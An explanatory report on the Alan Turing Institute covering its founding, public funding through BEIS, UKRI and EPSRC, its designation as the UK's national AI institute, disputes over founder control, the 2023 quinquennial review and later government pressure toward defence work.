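# The Alan Turing Institute as the UK's national institute for AI in the BEIS years

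## How was the Alan Turing Institute set up, and how did public money reach it?

The Alan Turing Institute is a British research organisation that serves as the country's national institute for artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. It occupies three floors of the British Library in London, employs researchers and software engineers, funds work at universities, and runs projects with companies and government departments. The universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London (UCL), and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of British research in those fields, founded it in 2015. The Institute began with data science, the extraction of knowledge from large datasets, and added AI to its remit in 2017.

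The Institute is an independent charity that has been funded mostly by public money. For most of its first eight years, that money came from the budget of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), the ministry responsible for science funding from July 2016 to February 2023. Most of it passed through other public bodies, which helped decide how much the Institute received and what the money was for. BEIS seldom paid the Institute directly, and neither founded nor ran it.

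### From a letter to a charity

The idea for the institute goes back to *The Age of Algorithms*, a letter that the Council for Science and Technology, a group of experts who advise the prime minister, sent to Downing Street on 7 June 2013. Five of its six recommendations concern skills, from training computing teachers to new master's and doctoral courses in data science. The sixth is that the government create a national centre for algorithms and applied data science with universities and industry, possibly named after Alan Turing, the wartime codebreaker and pioneer of computing.

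The Council thought that Britain had excellent university departments in computer science and mathematics but too few ways of turning their work into businesses and services. The Open Data Institute and the Connected Digital Economy Catapult already helped start-ups, and the Hartree Centre put supercomputers to practical use, but the Council thought none of them brought industry, academia and the public sector together on advanced computing research. The new centre was meant to do this, and also to advise policy makers, train senior people from business and public services, and attract leading researchers from abroad. The letter did not include a cost for the centre or rank its tasks by priority.

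Civil servants in the Government Office for Science turned the recommendation into a plan and a budget bid, according to the UK government's *How expert advice inspired the national centre for data science* (2026). The chancellor, George Osborne, announced the funding in his Budget of 19 March 2014. The UK government's *Plans for world class research centre in the UK* (2014) puts it at £42 million over five years. Research Live's *UK government to fund £42m big data research institute* reported at the time that the money came from the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (BIS), the predecessor of BEIS.

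Ministers left the choice of site and partners to EPSRC. The council picked the British Library and ran a competition among universities, which had drawn over 20 applicants by December 2014, according to the UK government's *New Turing Institute at London's Knowledge Quarter announced by Chancellor*. In the same announcement, the government promised university "spurs" that would spread the benefits across the whole country, including the "great northern cities". On 28 January 2015 the business secretary, Vince Cable, named the five winners (University of Edinburgh, *Scottish scientists join UK effort to get the measure of big data*, 2015), none of them in the north of England.

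Each of the five universities put in £5 million, the University of Cambridge reported that July. Their £25 million and the government's £42 million came to £67 million over five years, an average of £13.4 million a year, with 63% from the government. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, offered another £10 million for research.

The founders incorporated the Institute as a company on 26 March 2015 and signed their joint venture agreement five days later. The Institute joined the charity register on 6 July, according to Open Charities' *The Alan Turing Institute*, and began operating that month. EPSRC handed over formal responsibility for the accounts only in January 2016.

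The Institute is a company limited by guarantee, which means that it has members in place of shareholders and pays no dividends. The members are the six founders. Its directors are also trustees under charity law, so they have to use its money for its charitable object, which is public education in the data sciences through research, the exchange of knowledge and public engagement. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2022-23* sets out how the company's articles and the joint venture agreement compose the board. Each founder may appoint one trustee, further independent trustees may join, and the founders' appointees must always hold the majority. The state therefore had one seat by right, and EPSRC filled it. (The founders also held vetoes, which later became a grievance.)

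### The route from the Treasury to the Institute

In the BEIS years, core funding went from the Treasury to BEIS, then to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), then to EPSRC, and then to the Institute.

The Treasury set BEIS's spending limits at spending reviews. It dealt mainly in totals for whole departments. Unusually, in the 2014 Budget the chancellor announced the Institute by name and specified its funding.

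BEIS ministers then divided the research budget. Until March 2018 they funded EPSRC directly. EPSRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2015-16* (2016) describes the council as a non-departmental public body sponsored by BIS, meaning that the ministry funded it but it was not part of the ministry. BEIS took over as sponsor in July 2016. From April 2018 BEIS paid UKRI, a new body that brought the seven research councils together with Innovate UK, which supports business innovation, and Research England, which funds English universities. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017, which created UKRI, let the secretary of state attach conditions to the grant and direct how UKRI allocated it. It also required ministers to have regard to the Haldane principle, under which individual research proposals should be chosen after expert evaluation, such as peer review.

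UKRI divided the money among its councils and kept some for its own cross-council funds. EPSRC set the size and terms of the Institute's core grant and reviewed the Institute's performance on UKRI's behalf. The first £42 million came to £8.4 million a year, which was small next to the roughly £900 million a year that EPSRC was investing in research and training in 2015-16.

At the end of the funding chain, the trustees set the Institute's aims and strategic direction and approved its annual budget. Under the 2015 constitution the director answered to the board, although TechRadar's *Government pouring millions into Turing-inspired big data research institute* (2014) had said that the new institute's chief would report to the science minister, David Willetts. The founders chose the chair by unanimous decision, and a committee of the board ran the search for a director. Ministers did not make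 either appointment or set the research programme.

Ministers' influence over the Institute came through funding. BEIS could press for a larger or smaller research budget, or back a fund for a stated purpose, to which the Institute could then apply. It could also commission work directly, as it did with a demonstration "digital twin" of the UK energy system. This computer model lets officials test different levels of investment in heat pumps, rooftop solar panels and electric vehicle chargers and follow the effects to 2050. The Institute led the technical development and built the model with Energy Systems Catapult and Cityscape Digital.

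The funder could also set conditions. An independent panel assessed the Institute in 2023 for EPSRC's five-yearly review, published as the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). The panel advised EPSRC to withhold further core funding until the Institute had met four conditions, including a new governance structure, or agreed a timetable for meeting them. A charity's trustees can refuse such conditions, but a charity that depends on the grant would lose a lot of money by refusing.

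In February 2023 the government broke up BEIS, and the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over science and AI policy. Public money still reached the Institute through UKRI and EPSRC, which now came under DSIT.

### Core funding and programme grants

Core funding is the EPSRC grant that keeps the Institute open. The EPSRC review lists what it covered: office rent and facilities, IT, the pay of the executive team and the chair, the legal, finance and personnel departments, capital spending, and depreciation. It also met all or part of the cost of communications, events and programme management, and it underpinned some of the research programmes. (The Institute's own accounts describe the rent as something EPSRC paid on top of its award for operating costs; the review counts it as core.)

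A project grant pays for a named piece of work and ends with it. The Institute's accounts class most such grants as restricted funds, which it may spend only on the donor's purpose, while core funding is unrestricted. The review panel thought core funding was essential because other sponsors were unlikely to pay the operating costs. With those costs met, the Institute could seek research money from companies, foundations and departments. Funders call it leverage when one grant helps to attract others.

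EPSRC made its first core funding award in 2016, for five years. By the early 2020s it was awarding core funding one year at a time, and the founding universities had stopped contributing to it.

The largest public programme grant of the period funded AI for Science and Government, which the Institute set up in 2018. The grant came from UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund through EPSRC, and was separate from the core grant. Alan Wilson, the Institute's director of special projects, was "instrumental in securing" it (Alan Turing Institute, 2021). He had been one of the outside specialists who advised the Council for Science and Technology on its 2013 letter. The grant brought the Institute £12.1 million in the year to March 2022 and £9.1 million in the year after. By the Institute's count, the programme involved more than 400 researchers and produced over 600 papers and policy reports. One of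 its projects checked the statistics behind the Health Index, an annual score for the health of England that the Office for National Statistics compiles from more than 50 indicators. The Office's statisticians changed the weight of each indicator as a result.

Living with Machines, a programme that combined data science with the humanities, received money from the same fund through the Arts and Humanities Research Council. It brought in £1.9 million and then £1.5 million in the same two years. EPSRC also gave the Institute a one-off £10 million in 2021-22 to prepare for "Turing 2.0", a strategy that narrows its research to defence and national security, health, and the environment.

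In 2021-22, AI for Science and Government alone brought in more than the £9.0 million recorded in the accounts as EPSRC's core fund. Programme money on that scale let the Institute grow, but it was temporary. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows that income from government grants fell from £32.1 million in the year to March 2023 to £21.9 million the following year. The winding down of the two Strategic Priorities Fund programmes probably explains much of the drop.

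### One year's accounts

In the year to 31 March 2023, the last of the BEIS period, the Alan Turing Institute's total income was £52,454,311. DSIT was in place for the final weeks of that year. The table groups the entries in the Institute's accounts by source.

| Source of income, 2022-23 | £ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| EPSRC core fund | 10.08 | 19% |
| EPSRC Ecosystem Leadership Award | 5.00 | 10% |
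| AI for Science and Government | 9.14 | 17% |
| Living with Machines | 1.53 | 3% |
| Other research council grants | 5.00 | 10% |
| Founding universities | 1.38 | 3% |
| Other universities | 2.61 | 5% |
| Strategic partners and other research grants | 10.62 | 20% |
| Trading and investment income | 6.85 | 13% |
| Donations | 0.24 | under 1% |

The review panel put core funding at £15 million a year, but no single entry in the accounts matches that figure. The accounts list a core fund of £10.08 million. EPSRC added a £5 million Ecosystem Leadership Award that year to help the Institute bring the wider AI community together and continue its move to Turing 2.0. The two grants total £15.08 million, which is presumably the figure the panel used. The core fund alone was 19% of income, and the combined amount was 29%.

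Much of the Institute's money outside its core funding was also public. The Charity Commission records £32.13 million in government grants and £5.63 million in government contracts that year, together 72% of the Institute's income. The contract figure equals the whole income of Turing Innovations Limited, the Institute's trading subsidiary, which houses its defence and security fund. The Institute also raised a good deal from companies, including £1.7 million (most of it in kind) from NATS, the air traffic control company, £1.0 million from the drug maker Roche and £0.9 million from the consultancy Accenture.

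The Institute spent £47.3 million in the same year. It spent £22.6 million of that on staff, which was 1.5 times the core fund and the Ecosystem Leadership Award combined, so fixed-term grants and contracts had to fund a substantial part of the payroll of about 350 people. It gave another £11.2 million in research grants, mostly to universities. The five founding universities received £3.65 million of this grant money and paid in £1.38 million.

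## How did a data science institute become the national institute for AI?

On 15 October 2017, just over two years after the Institute opened, the government published *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* (Hall and Pesenti, 2017), an independent review it had commissioned. The review made 18 recommendations on data, skills, research and the adoption of AI. Wendy Hall was a professor of computer science at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti was chief executive of BenevolentTech, an AI company.

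### What the review asked for

Hall and Pesenti wanted the Institute to become the national institute for AI and data science, on two conditions. It should be "truly national and no longer limited to five universities", and it should adopt a stated aim that puts AI at the centre of its mission (UK government, *Recommendations of the review*, 2017).

Three other recommendations gave the Institute work. It was to partner in the Turing AI Fellowships, an international scheme with its own fund for recruiting leading researchers. It was to work with EPSRC, the Science and Technology Facilities Council and Jisc, which provides digital services to universities, to coordinate demand for computing capacity and negotiate on behalf of British researchers. It was also to develop a framework for explaining decisions made by AI with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.

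Pesenti later told a House of Lords committee that the reviewers had picked an institute for data science because of its name. "Turing is one of the most recognised names in AI", he said, and nobody was going to found a second Turing institute. He also said that people in industry doubted the Institute's effectiveness and delivery, and that it needed to "step up". The reviewers therefore chose the Institute more for its name than for its record, which was only two years long.

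### The government's response

The Institute was already expanding when ministers set out its role in AI. On 21 November 2017, Oxford Mathematics (2017) announced that Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle and Queen Mary University of London were set to join. Alan Wilson, then the Institute's chief executive, said it was extending its network "in recognition of our role as a national institute". Later that month, ministers said in the Budget and the Industrial Strategy that the Institute would become the national research centre for AI.

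Birmingham, Bristol, Exeter and Southampton followed, and all eight universities joined in 2018, according to Open Charities. The Institute now had partners in the northern cities the government had mentioned in 2014. But the new universities joined as partners without becoming members of the company, so the six founders kept control. None of the 13 universities was in Wales or Northern Ireland.

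On 26 April 2018 the government published its full response to the review, an agreement with industry called the *AI Sector Deal*. Greg Clark, the BEIS secretary, and Matt Hancock, the culture secretary, signed the foreword with Hall and Pesenti. Ministers promised to support the Institute's growth into a "national academic institute" for data science and AI. They also promised to consult the Institute's forthcoming reviews of how different sectors could use AI, and repeated the plan for guidance with the ICO.

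The word "academic" was new. Hall and Pesenti had written "national institute", and the November announcement had referred to a national research centre. Ministers were going to help the Institute earn the title, but elsewhere in the Sector Deal they already called it "the national institute for data science and AI". It is hard to say when the Institute became the national institute for AI, because ministers never issued a formal instrument and used several versions of the title.

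The whole package came to just under £1 billion. When a minister, Lord Ashton of Hyde, presented it to the Lords that day, Lord Clement-Jones, who thought the deal was mostly "a packaging up" of earlier commitments, asked how much of the money was new. Ashton answered that about £600 million was new, roughly half of it from industry, and that £342 million came from existing budgets (Hansard, 2018). He did not say how much of the new money, if any, would go to the Institute.

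### The Lords committee's doubts

Clement-Jones had just chaired a nine-month inquiry by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), came out ten days before the Sector Deal and has a short section headed "A National Institute for AI". The committee welcomed the Institute's new focus and thought it could fill the role, but warned that this "must not simply be a matter of rebranding".

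David Barber, a computer scientist and fellow of the Institute, had told the committee that the Institute wanted to do more AI but could not easily do so with the money it had. The committee asked the government to make sure that the Institute's funding and structure were sufficient for its "new expanded remit". It also wanted the government to check whether the Institute's reliance on academics seconded from universities still suited a national centre.

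The committee urged the Institute to learn from AI institutes in Germany and Canada. Germany had founded its Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in 1988. The Vector Institute in Toronto was starting with C$90 million from the governments of Ontario and Canada and C$80 million from companies, and its chief scientific adviser was the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Peers were also unsure how the Institute would fit in with the other bodies that ministers were creating. The main ones were these:

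| Body | Main task | Status in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Office for AI | Develop and deliver government policy on AI | Joint unit of BEIS and the culture department |
| AI Council | Advise ministers and oversee the Sector Deal | Committee of figures from industry and academia |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Advise on the ethical use of data and AI | New advisory body, which ministers meant to put into law |
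| Alan Turing Institute | Lead academic research in AI | Independent charity |

One witness, Nicola Perrin, had complained of "a proliferation of different bodies" even before ministers announced these new ones. Asked whether the Institute had the capacity for its role, the BEIS minister Lord Henley replied that in such an uncertain field it was best to "let a thousand things bloom". But the committee recommended that the Office for AI coordinate the new bodies, and that they agree their work programmes with one another every quarter. It also wanted the public to know which body to turn to for authoritative advice.

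Hancock told the committee that the Institute was "essentially the champion of artificial intelligence research" and should not also do the government's thinking on ethics, because he wanted it to be free to take industrial sponsorship and work directly for companies. That would be the job of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In practice, the Institute worked on ethics too. The government had already accepted the plan for it to work on explaining AI decisions, which is partly an ethical question, and in 2019 it published guidance on AI ethics, which EPSRC says a dozen government departments have since put into practice.

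The BEIS secretary presented the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) to Parliament in June 2018. In it, ministers said that the Institute agreed on the need for coordination and was planning collaborations with institutes in Germany, France and Canada. They said it was also tying its fellowships to projects and had enlarged its in-house team of research engineers and data scientists. Seven months after announcing the role, ministers had not settled how to pay for it, and the government and UKRI were "currently exploring future funding options" that would let the Institute add AI to its existing remit.

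More than two years later, the digital minister Caroline Dinenage and the science minister Amanda Solloway accepted that the government still needed to focus on "the right arrangements between institutions". They were responding to a later report from the Lords, in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

### What the title conferred

The Institute became the national institute for AI without an Act of Parliament, and it remained a charity with the same constitution as when it worked only on data science. Hancock had a different model in mind for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. He compared it to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the fertility treatment regulator established by an Act of 1990.

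The review gave the Institute particular jobs, but neither Hall and Pesenti nor ministers spelled out what duties a national institute had to other universities, companies or the government. EPSRC's 2023 review panel found that nobody had defined how the Institute should work for government and the public sector, or with businesses.

The title did not bring much new core funding either. In the Sector Deal, ministers listed £42 million of EPSRC funding for the Institute among their support for AI. This was presumably the original grant, which the chancellor had announced before the Institute had anything to do with AI. Excluding the one-off award for Turing 2.0, EPSRC's core fund in 2021-22 was 7% above the yearly average of that grant, a smaller rise than inflation. The national role may have helped the Institute win its large programme grants, but those were temporary.

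The Turing AI Fellowships also show how little the title of national institute determined the Institute's role. In the Sector Deal, the government promised an initial group of ten fellows, to keep "the best and brightest AI researchers in the UK", and industry agreed to support the scheme. The Institute was a partner in the scheme and shared its name, but in the main rounds, in 2020 and 2021, UKRI ran the competitions and awarded the grants, and universities employed the fellows. The Institute could gain prestige and contacts from the scheme, but it could not use those fellowships to build its own research staff.

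The name also caused confusion. The Institute already had its own "Turing Fellows", mostly university academics affiliated with it, such as Barber. The Lords committee seems to have mistaken the new fellowships for doctoral studentships.

Hall and Pesenti had also wanted the Institute to help negotiate for computing on behalf of researchers across the country. But by the time of the Sector Deal, UKRI had set up its own advisory board on computing infrastructure, reporting to its chief executive. The deal's main announcement on computing was that the University of Cambridge would open its new supercomputer to AI companies.

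### "Added" or "clarified"

The Institute has described the 2017 change in two ways. It usually says that it "added" AI to its remit after a "government recommendation", for example in The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute*. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) also says that AI was "added". But in its Open Charities profile, which dates from 2024 or later, the Institute attributes the change to a "stakeholder recommendation" and writes that "we clarified that our remit covered artificial intelligence".

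The recommendation came from an independent review by Hall and Pesenti, and ministers then adopted it. Neither version gets this quite right, but "government recommendation" is a fair shorthand, while "stakeholder" omits the government's role entirely.

"Added" fits the record better than "clarified", because people at the time treated the change as an extension. The committee wrote of an expanded remit, ministers were looking for money to pay for it, and the review had asked for a mission centred on AI, which is more than permission to work on it. There is still a case for "clarified". Machine learning, the branch of AI behind most recent progress, overlaps heavily with data science, and the government's 2018 reply reported that the Institute saw the same core scientific skills in both. The charity's object, public education in the data sciences, is also broad enough to cover a lot of AI.

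### Another call for a national institute

In January 2021 the AI Council published a roadmap for the government's AI policy. It called for a commitment to make the Institute truly national, and for assured long-term public funding so that the Institute and others could plan ahead. Hall and Pesenti had asked for a "truly national" institute more than three years earlier. The Council evidently thought that adding eight university partners had not been enough to make it one.

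The government's National AI Strategy, published that September, gave the Institute specific tasks, such as helping to update the public sector's guidance on AI ethics and safety, but left the Office for AI in charge of the strategy as a whole. In 2022 the Institute also became a core partner in the AI Standards Hub, which works on technical standards for AI. But it did not receive the assured funding. The 2023 panel concluded that single-year core grants had kept the Institute from planning further ahead or starting multi-year programmes without considerable risk.

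### The four attributes

By 2023 the Institute had used the title for more than five years, and EPSRC's panel had to judge how well it was performing the role. The panel found "multiple interpretations" of the term among the people it interviewed. It drew up four attributes it considered essential for this particular institute rather than attempting a complete definition, which it thought would need a much wider discussion across government, research and the AI field.

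The panel wanted the Institute to bring together the best people and organisations from across British AI, beyond its established partners. This included sharing knowledge and encouraging useful work led by others. By 2023 the Institute had built a large network, and some companies and overseas partners called it a "one-stop shop" for reaching British academics. But some researchers felt shut out, and several academics worried that the Institute was competing with them for grants and contracts.

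The panel also wrote that a national institute should be independent, "unbeholden to either corporate or other vested interests", with a board that protects its impartiality and on which no single member has a veto. This fits poorly with what Hancock had told the Lords, since he had wanted the Institute to be free to take companies' money and work for them. The panel expected the Institute to raise more outside income, but it saw a possible tension between money from large partners and the national role, on which the core grant depended, and asked for controls to manage this.

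A national institute should represent the country abroad and be a main point of contact for foreign researchers and governments. The panel's international interviewees praised the Institute's profile and prestige, but those based in the UK were less confident that it could speak for them.

Finally, the Institute should have a defined role towards government. The panel left open whether that meant giving advice, doing research commissioned by departments, or both, but it wanted a clear register of interests either way. Some departments trusted the Institute's advice, while others told the panel that it could not always respond as quickly as they needed. Views differed on whether any single body could be the definitive adviser on AI, and the panel noted that the panel had no power to give the Institute that position. The Institute would need a mandate from above EPSRC and a lot more money to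 take on such a role at scale. The panel recommended that the government, UKRI and the Institute work together to define a national institute more fully.

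## Who controlled the Institute, and why was that disputed?

The six founders controlled the Institute through the company's articles and their joint venture agreement. The 2023 panel asked for a board on which nobody held a veto, which would have required the founders to give up powers they had held from the start.

### The founders' powers

The founders' appointees had a guaranteed majority on the board and could remove the independent trustees. In March 2021 the board had 11 trustees, six appointed by the founders and five independent.

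The chair was one of the independents. The founders had to choose the chair unanimously, so any one of them could block a candidate. Removing a chair also required a unanimous decision according to the Alan Turing Institute's annual report for 2020-21, but a majority decision according to the following year's report (Alan Turing Institute, 2022).

The founders also kept some decisions, known as reserved matters, for themselves as members of the company. In 2021, for instance, the board needed their formal approval to run the search for a new chair. The chair, Howard Covington, stood down on 18 March 2022 and his successor, Douglas Gurr, started on 1 July, leaving the post empty for over three months. The founders had handed over the search the previous autumn, so they probably did not cause the gap.

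On paper, the trustees met up to five times a year and left the day-to-day running of the Institute to the executive team.

### The 2023 review

Most of what is known about how control of the Institute worked in practice comes from the quinquennial review. UKRI reviews every institute it funds, and EPSRC ran this review on its behalf. Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel, which had no members from the founding universities. Two of the six other members came from Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and the rest came from the London School of Economics, Oxford Brookes University, the Department for Transport and UK Quantum.

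The panel first met on 10 May 2023, gave the Institute draft feedback in September and finished its report in December. It read the Institute's documents and interviewed 61 people, more than half of whom worked for the Institute or sat on its board or advisory groups. UKRI's auditors ran two parallel audits of the Institute's governance and its use of grants.

The panel found that the joint venture agreement involved trustees in operational decisions and gave "each member of the Board a veto over decisions". Changes therefore needed unanimous consent from a board that met only a few times a year. The panel wrote that this had made some decisions slow and difficult, and called the structure a "hindrance" to the Institute's national role. It also saw a risk that the founding universities' views would crowd out everyone else's.

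But the panel did not name any decision that a veto had stopped or delayed, so it is hard to know how often trustees used their vetoes, or whether executives avoided proposals that somebody might block. The descriptions of the board in the 2020-21 and 2021-22 annual reports do not mention a general veto. The main risks that the trustees listed in 2022 concerned funding, legal compliance, commercial income, data security and the misuse of AI, not slow decisions. The clearest public evidence of a veto from before 2023 is the rule on choosing the chair.

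UKRI's governance auditors were less critical than the panel. They gave the Institute "moderate assurance", the rating for an organisation that needs some improvements to its governance, risk management and controls. They thought it had a good system of governance overall and took a robust approach to risk, but they wanted the founders to renegotiate the constitution and saw a case for an internal auditor, which the Institute had decided not to appoint. The auditors were mainly checking whether the existing system worked, while the panel was asking whether it suited a national institute, since a charity with sound procedures can still answer to the wrong people. The headline of Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) is harsher than the auditors' verdict and not quite how the panel put it.

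There are other reasons to treat the review with caution. EPSRC commissioned it and provided its secretariat. Kedar Pandya of EPSRC sat on the panel as an adviser, and the panel also addressed its advice to him. He then signed off the report for EPSRC and wrote EPSRC's reply. Dstl, which employed two of the panel members, was a partner of the Institute and funded some of its defence research. The panel interviewed only two of the five trustees appointed by the founding universities, so the people with most to lose had a limited hearing. The panel also started work three months after the government broke up BEIS, and mostly looked ahead to the next five years. Still, it criticised EPSRC as well as the Institute, which makes it harder to dismiss the review as the funder's case against the universities.

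### Control without core funding

In 2015 the universities' control reflected their share of the initial budget, but by the time of the review they no longer paid towards core funding.

The Institute's annual reports show that its income from the founding and partner universities fell from £13 million in 2019-20 to £6.5 million in 2020-21 and £2.3 million in 2021-22. The Institute blamed the first fall on the pandemic, which had squeezed university budgets. It applied to the research councils and received £7.3 million, partly to replace the lost contributions and partly to cover its spending on a database of critical care patients. The founders kept all their rights although the state was now paying part of the universities' share.

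The panel thought this was "hard to justify". In its view, the universities' original investment had been tied to the first round of public money and did not entitle them to control what came later. It also thought the founders' control had made the Institute look closed to outsiders, especially other academics, while it claimed to act for the whole country.

The founding universities had some case for keeping their majority on the board. They had taken on the risk of starting the Institute, and the panel itself acknowledged their "immense contribution". Their majority also kept the charity at some distance from the state, since EPSRC paid most of the core costs but appointed only one trustee. Replacing university control with a more independent board would not necessarily make the Institute more independent of its funder.

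The universities that controlled the board also received much of the Institute's money. Grants to founding and partner universities made up 40% of its spending in 2021-22. Trustees had to declare their interests, and the Institute disclosed its transactions with their institutions in its accounts. The arrangement was still bound to look bad to universities outside the group, though the panel did not accuse anyone of steering grants to their own university.

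The eight universities that joined in 2018 had a forum, the University Partners Board, but it could only advise the director. Universities with no formal tie to the Institute had even less say. Some people told the panel that new partners faced complicated paperwork or could not find a way in. The panel itself thought the Institute's past work with users of its research had been selective and based on "local and established partnerships".

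The Institute also competed with universities for UKRI grants and contracts, and its core grant paid for the managers, lawyers and offices that supported its bids. Several academics feared that this would distort the field. Universities also receive public money towards their overheads, so it is unclear how big an advantage the Institute had. The panel did not want to ban the Institute from competing, but it asked EPSRC and the Institute to agree when the Institute could enter UKRI competitions. It also asked the Institute to explain how each bid would fit in with work elsewhere.

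These complaints may not be typical of British academics. Only about eight of the 61 interviewees were academics at British universities for whom the review lists no role at the Institute, and the panel did not record who made which complaint. The panel also heard opposing views, including on whether a single university could have carried out the Institute's programmes and on how well the Institute worked with all parts of the country.

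### EPSRC's several roles

EPSRC was a founder of the Institute, appointed one of its trustees, paid most of its core costs and ran the review of its performance. EPSRC's appointee, Neil Viner, also chaired the board's audit and risk committee in 2021 and 2022. As a trustee, Viner had to put the charity's interests first, even though Viner's employer decided how much money it received.

The panel found it difficult to work out how the Institute had used the core grant, even though EPSRC had a trustee in charge of the audit committee, an arrangement that should have kept it well informed. EPSRC had not made clear what it wanted the Institute to report, and UKRI's governance auditors thought that clearer requirements would "ease some tensions".

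The panel also blamed EPSRC for the one-year core awards. If the Institute hired staff or promised grants for longer than a year, it did so without knowing whether it could pay for them. The panel called one-year awards "detrimental" and recommended core awards of at least five years.

EPSRC had moved to shorter awards in stages. In November 2019 it promised £5 million a year for core operating costs in 2020-21 and 2021-22, and the one-year awards followed. The Institute had some protection because by March 2022 it held £25.1 million in free reserves, against a target of about £10 million. It could have used some of this to start longer programmes, but salaries would have continued after the money was spent.

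There is evidence that uncertainty about funding was doing damage before the review. The joint venture agreement provided for a Scientific Advisory Board of international experts. Because the funding model and the national AI strategy were uncertain, the trustees decided in 2020-21 that the board did not need to meet. They stood its members down the following year and had not replaced them by March 2024. The Institute therefore had no independent scientific board while it drew up Turing 2.0, and UKRI's auditors later told it to find a way to get outside strategic advice.

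The panel also advised UKRI and EPSRC not to use the model behind the Institute again, there or elsewhere, without understanding the consequences.

### The new constitution

The panel's first condition for further core funding was a new constitution by the end of 2024, agreed between the trustees and EPSRC. The founders moved faster than that. They adopted new articles and a new joint venture agreement on 8 February 2024, before EPSRC had even published the review. These are the main changes, as the Institute's annual reports describe them:

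| | 2015 constitution | From February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' trustees | Each founder appoints one | Each founder may nominate a shortlist, and the board chooses |
| Balance of the board | Founders' appointees always hold the majority | Independent trustees at least equal the founders' nominees |
| Choosing the chair | Founders, unanimously | Board, by a supermajority |
| Removing the chair | Founders | Board, by a simple majority |
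| Deadlock | No casting vote mentioned | Chair has the casting vote |

Jean Innes, who had become chief executive in 2023, called governance the "most crucial condition" and described the new documents as a major step towards a truly national institute. Pandya welcomed the panel's conditions on behalf of EPSRC and promised a funding model in the spirit of the review, but did not defend the one-year awards. UKRI announced the findings in *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, which puts long-term core funding first and covers governance in a single sentence.

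In April 2024 UKRI awarded the Institute £100 million over five years. The Alan Turing Institute called this its first multi-year investment since 2015, which overlooks the two-year award of 2019.

The founders gave up a lot, but they remained the only members of the company. Each kept the right to a board seat, and together they kept some reserved matters. No other university gained a right to a seat. The board also changed slowly. At the end of March 2024 it still had five trustees from the founding universities and only four independents. EPSRC's seat had been vacant since Viner left in August 2023.

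### A minister's letter

The new constitution made the board more independent of the universities, but in July 2025 Peter Kyle, the DSIT secretary, tested its independence from the government. He wrote to Gurr asking the Institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first, which broadly means AI that Britain can build and run for itself. He also wanted executives with a relevant background to lead the change. In the letter, quoted in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025), Kyle acknowledged the Institute's independence but argued that its "current reliance on public funding" made it imperative that it deliver value for money.

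Ministers could not direct the trustees, so Kyle used funding to influence the Institute. BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025) reported that he offered to maintain defence and security research funding for three years, but made further government investment depend on the Institute delivering this vision. Little more than a year into a five-year settlement meant to give the Institute security, the letter also raised the possibility of reviewing its long-term funding in 2026.

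Gurr and Innes replied on 15 August that the Institute would "step up" its defence work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). They wrote that it was their duty to help protect the country. Innes announced within weeks that she would leave. The Institute kept its work on health and the environment, but the letter clearly influenced its priorities.

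Much of the project cuts came from the Institute's own strategy, which the 2023 panel had supported, so Kyle can't be credited with the whole overhaul. Computer Weekly linked his letter to a transformation in which the Institute dropped 78 projects. But the Institute's chief scientist had said in April, three months before the letter, that only 22 of its 104 projects would continue.

At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter expressing no confidence in the Institute's leaders. UKRI received an anonymous whistleblowing complaint but passed it to the Institute to investigate. The science minister, Lord Vallance, said in a written answer in September 2025 that the Institute was independent and responsible for handling complaints about itself. The Institute said that an independent investigation had found no concerns.

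Vallance had taken a broader view of the government's role that May. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Science and Innovation* (2025), he told peers that the Institute was an independent charity, but that its public funding gave the government "a clear responsibility" to make sure it was well run. He also said that six universities had set it up, but the founders were five universities and the government's own research council. The government was willing to press the Institute on its strategy and leadership, but left it to handle complaints about its leaders.

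Staff then took their concerns to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales and does not get its authority from DSIT or UKRI. By early September 2025 the Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). In 2026 it reminded the trustees of their duties. Under charity law, they had to decide for themselves whether a shift towards defence would serve the Institute's charitable purpose. They could consider the risk of losing public money, but could not treat a minister's letter as settling the question.

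## Did the public get value for its money?

EPSRC, which commissioned the 2023 review, asked the panel to judge the Institute's value for money and to consider whether another way of funding the work would be better. The panel found "clear value" in the Institute's first five years but did not estimate what universities could have done with the same money.

People who argued about value for money often meant different things by it. Good research can be poor value if a university would have done it anyway. An institute can be useful to government departments but miss the most important development in its field. It can also do good work but be unable to show what that work cost.

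### What could a university have done?

The panel saw "strong evidence" that the Institute's research was of high quality. This was an expert judgement, and the panel published no comparison with university departments. The Institute had chosen the five activities it presented to the panel as its "Jewels in the Crown". The panel added some favourites of its own, including IceNet, a deep learning system that forecasts Arctic sea ice six months ahead. According to the review, IceNet is more accurate than traditional methods and uses 2,000 times less computing.

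The panel thought that only parts of the Institute did additional work, meaning work that others could not easily do or that ordinary research grants would not easily fund. It gave examples of this work but did not name the programmes it thought were not additional.

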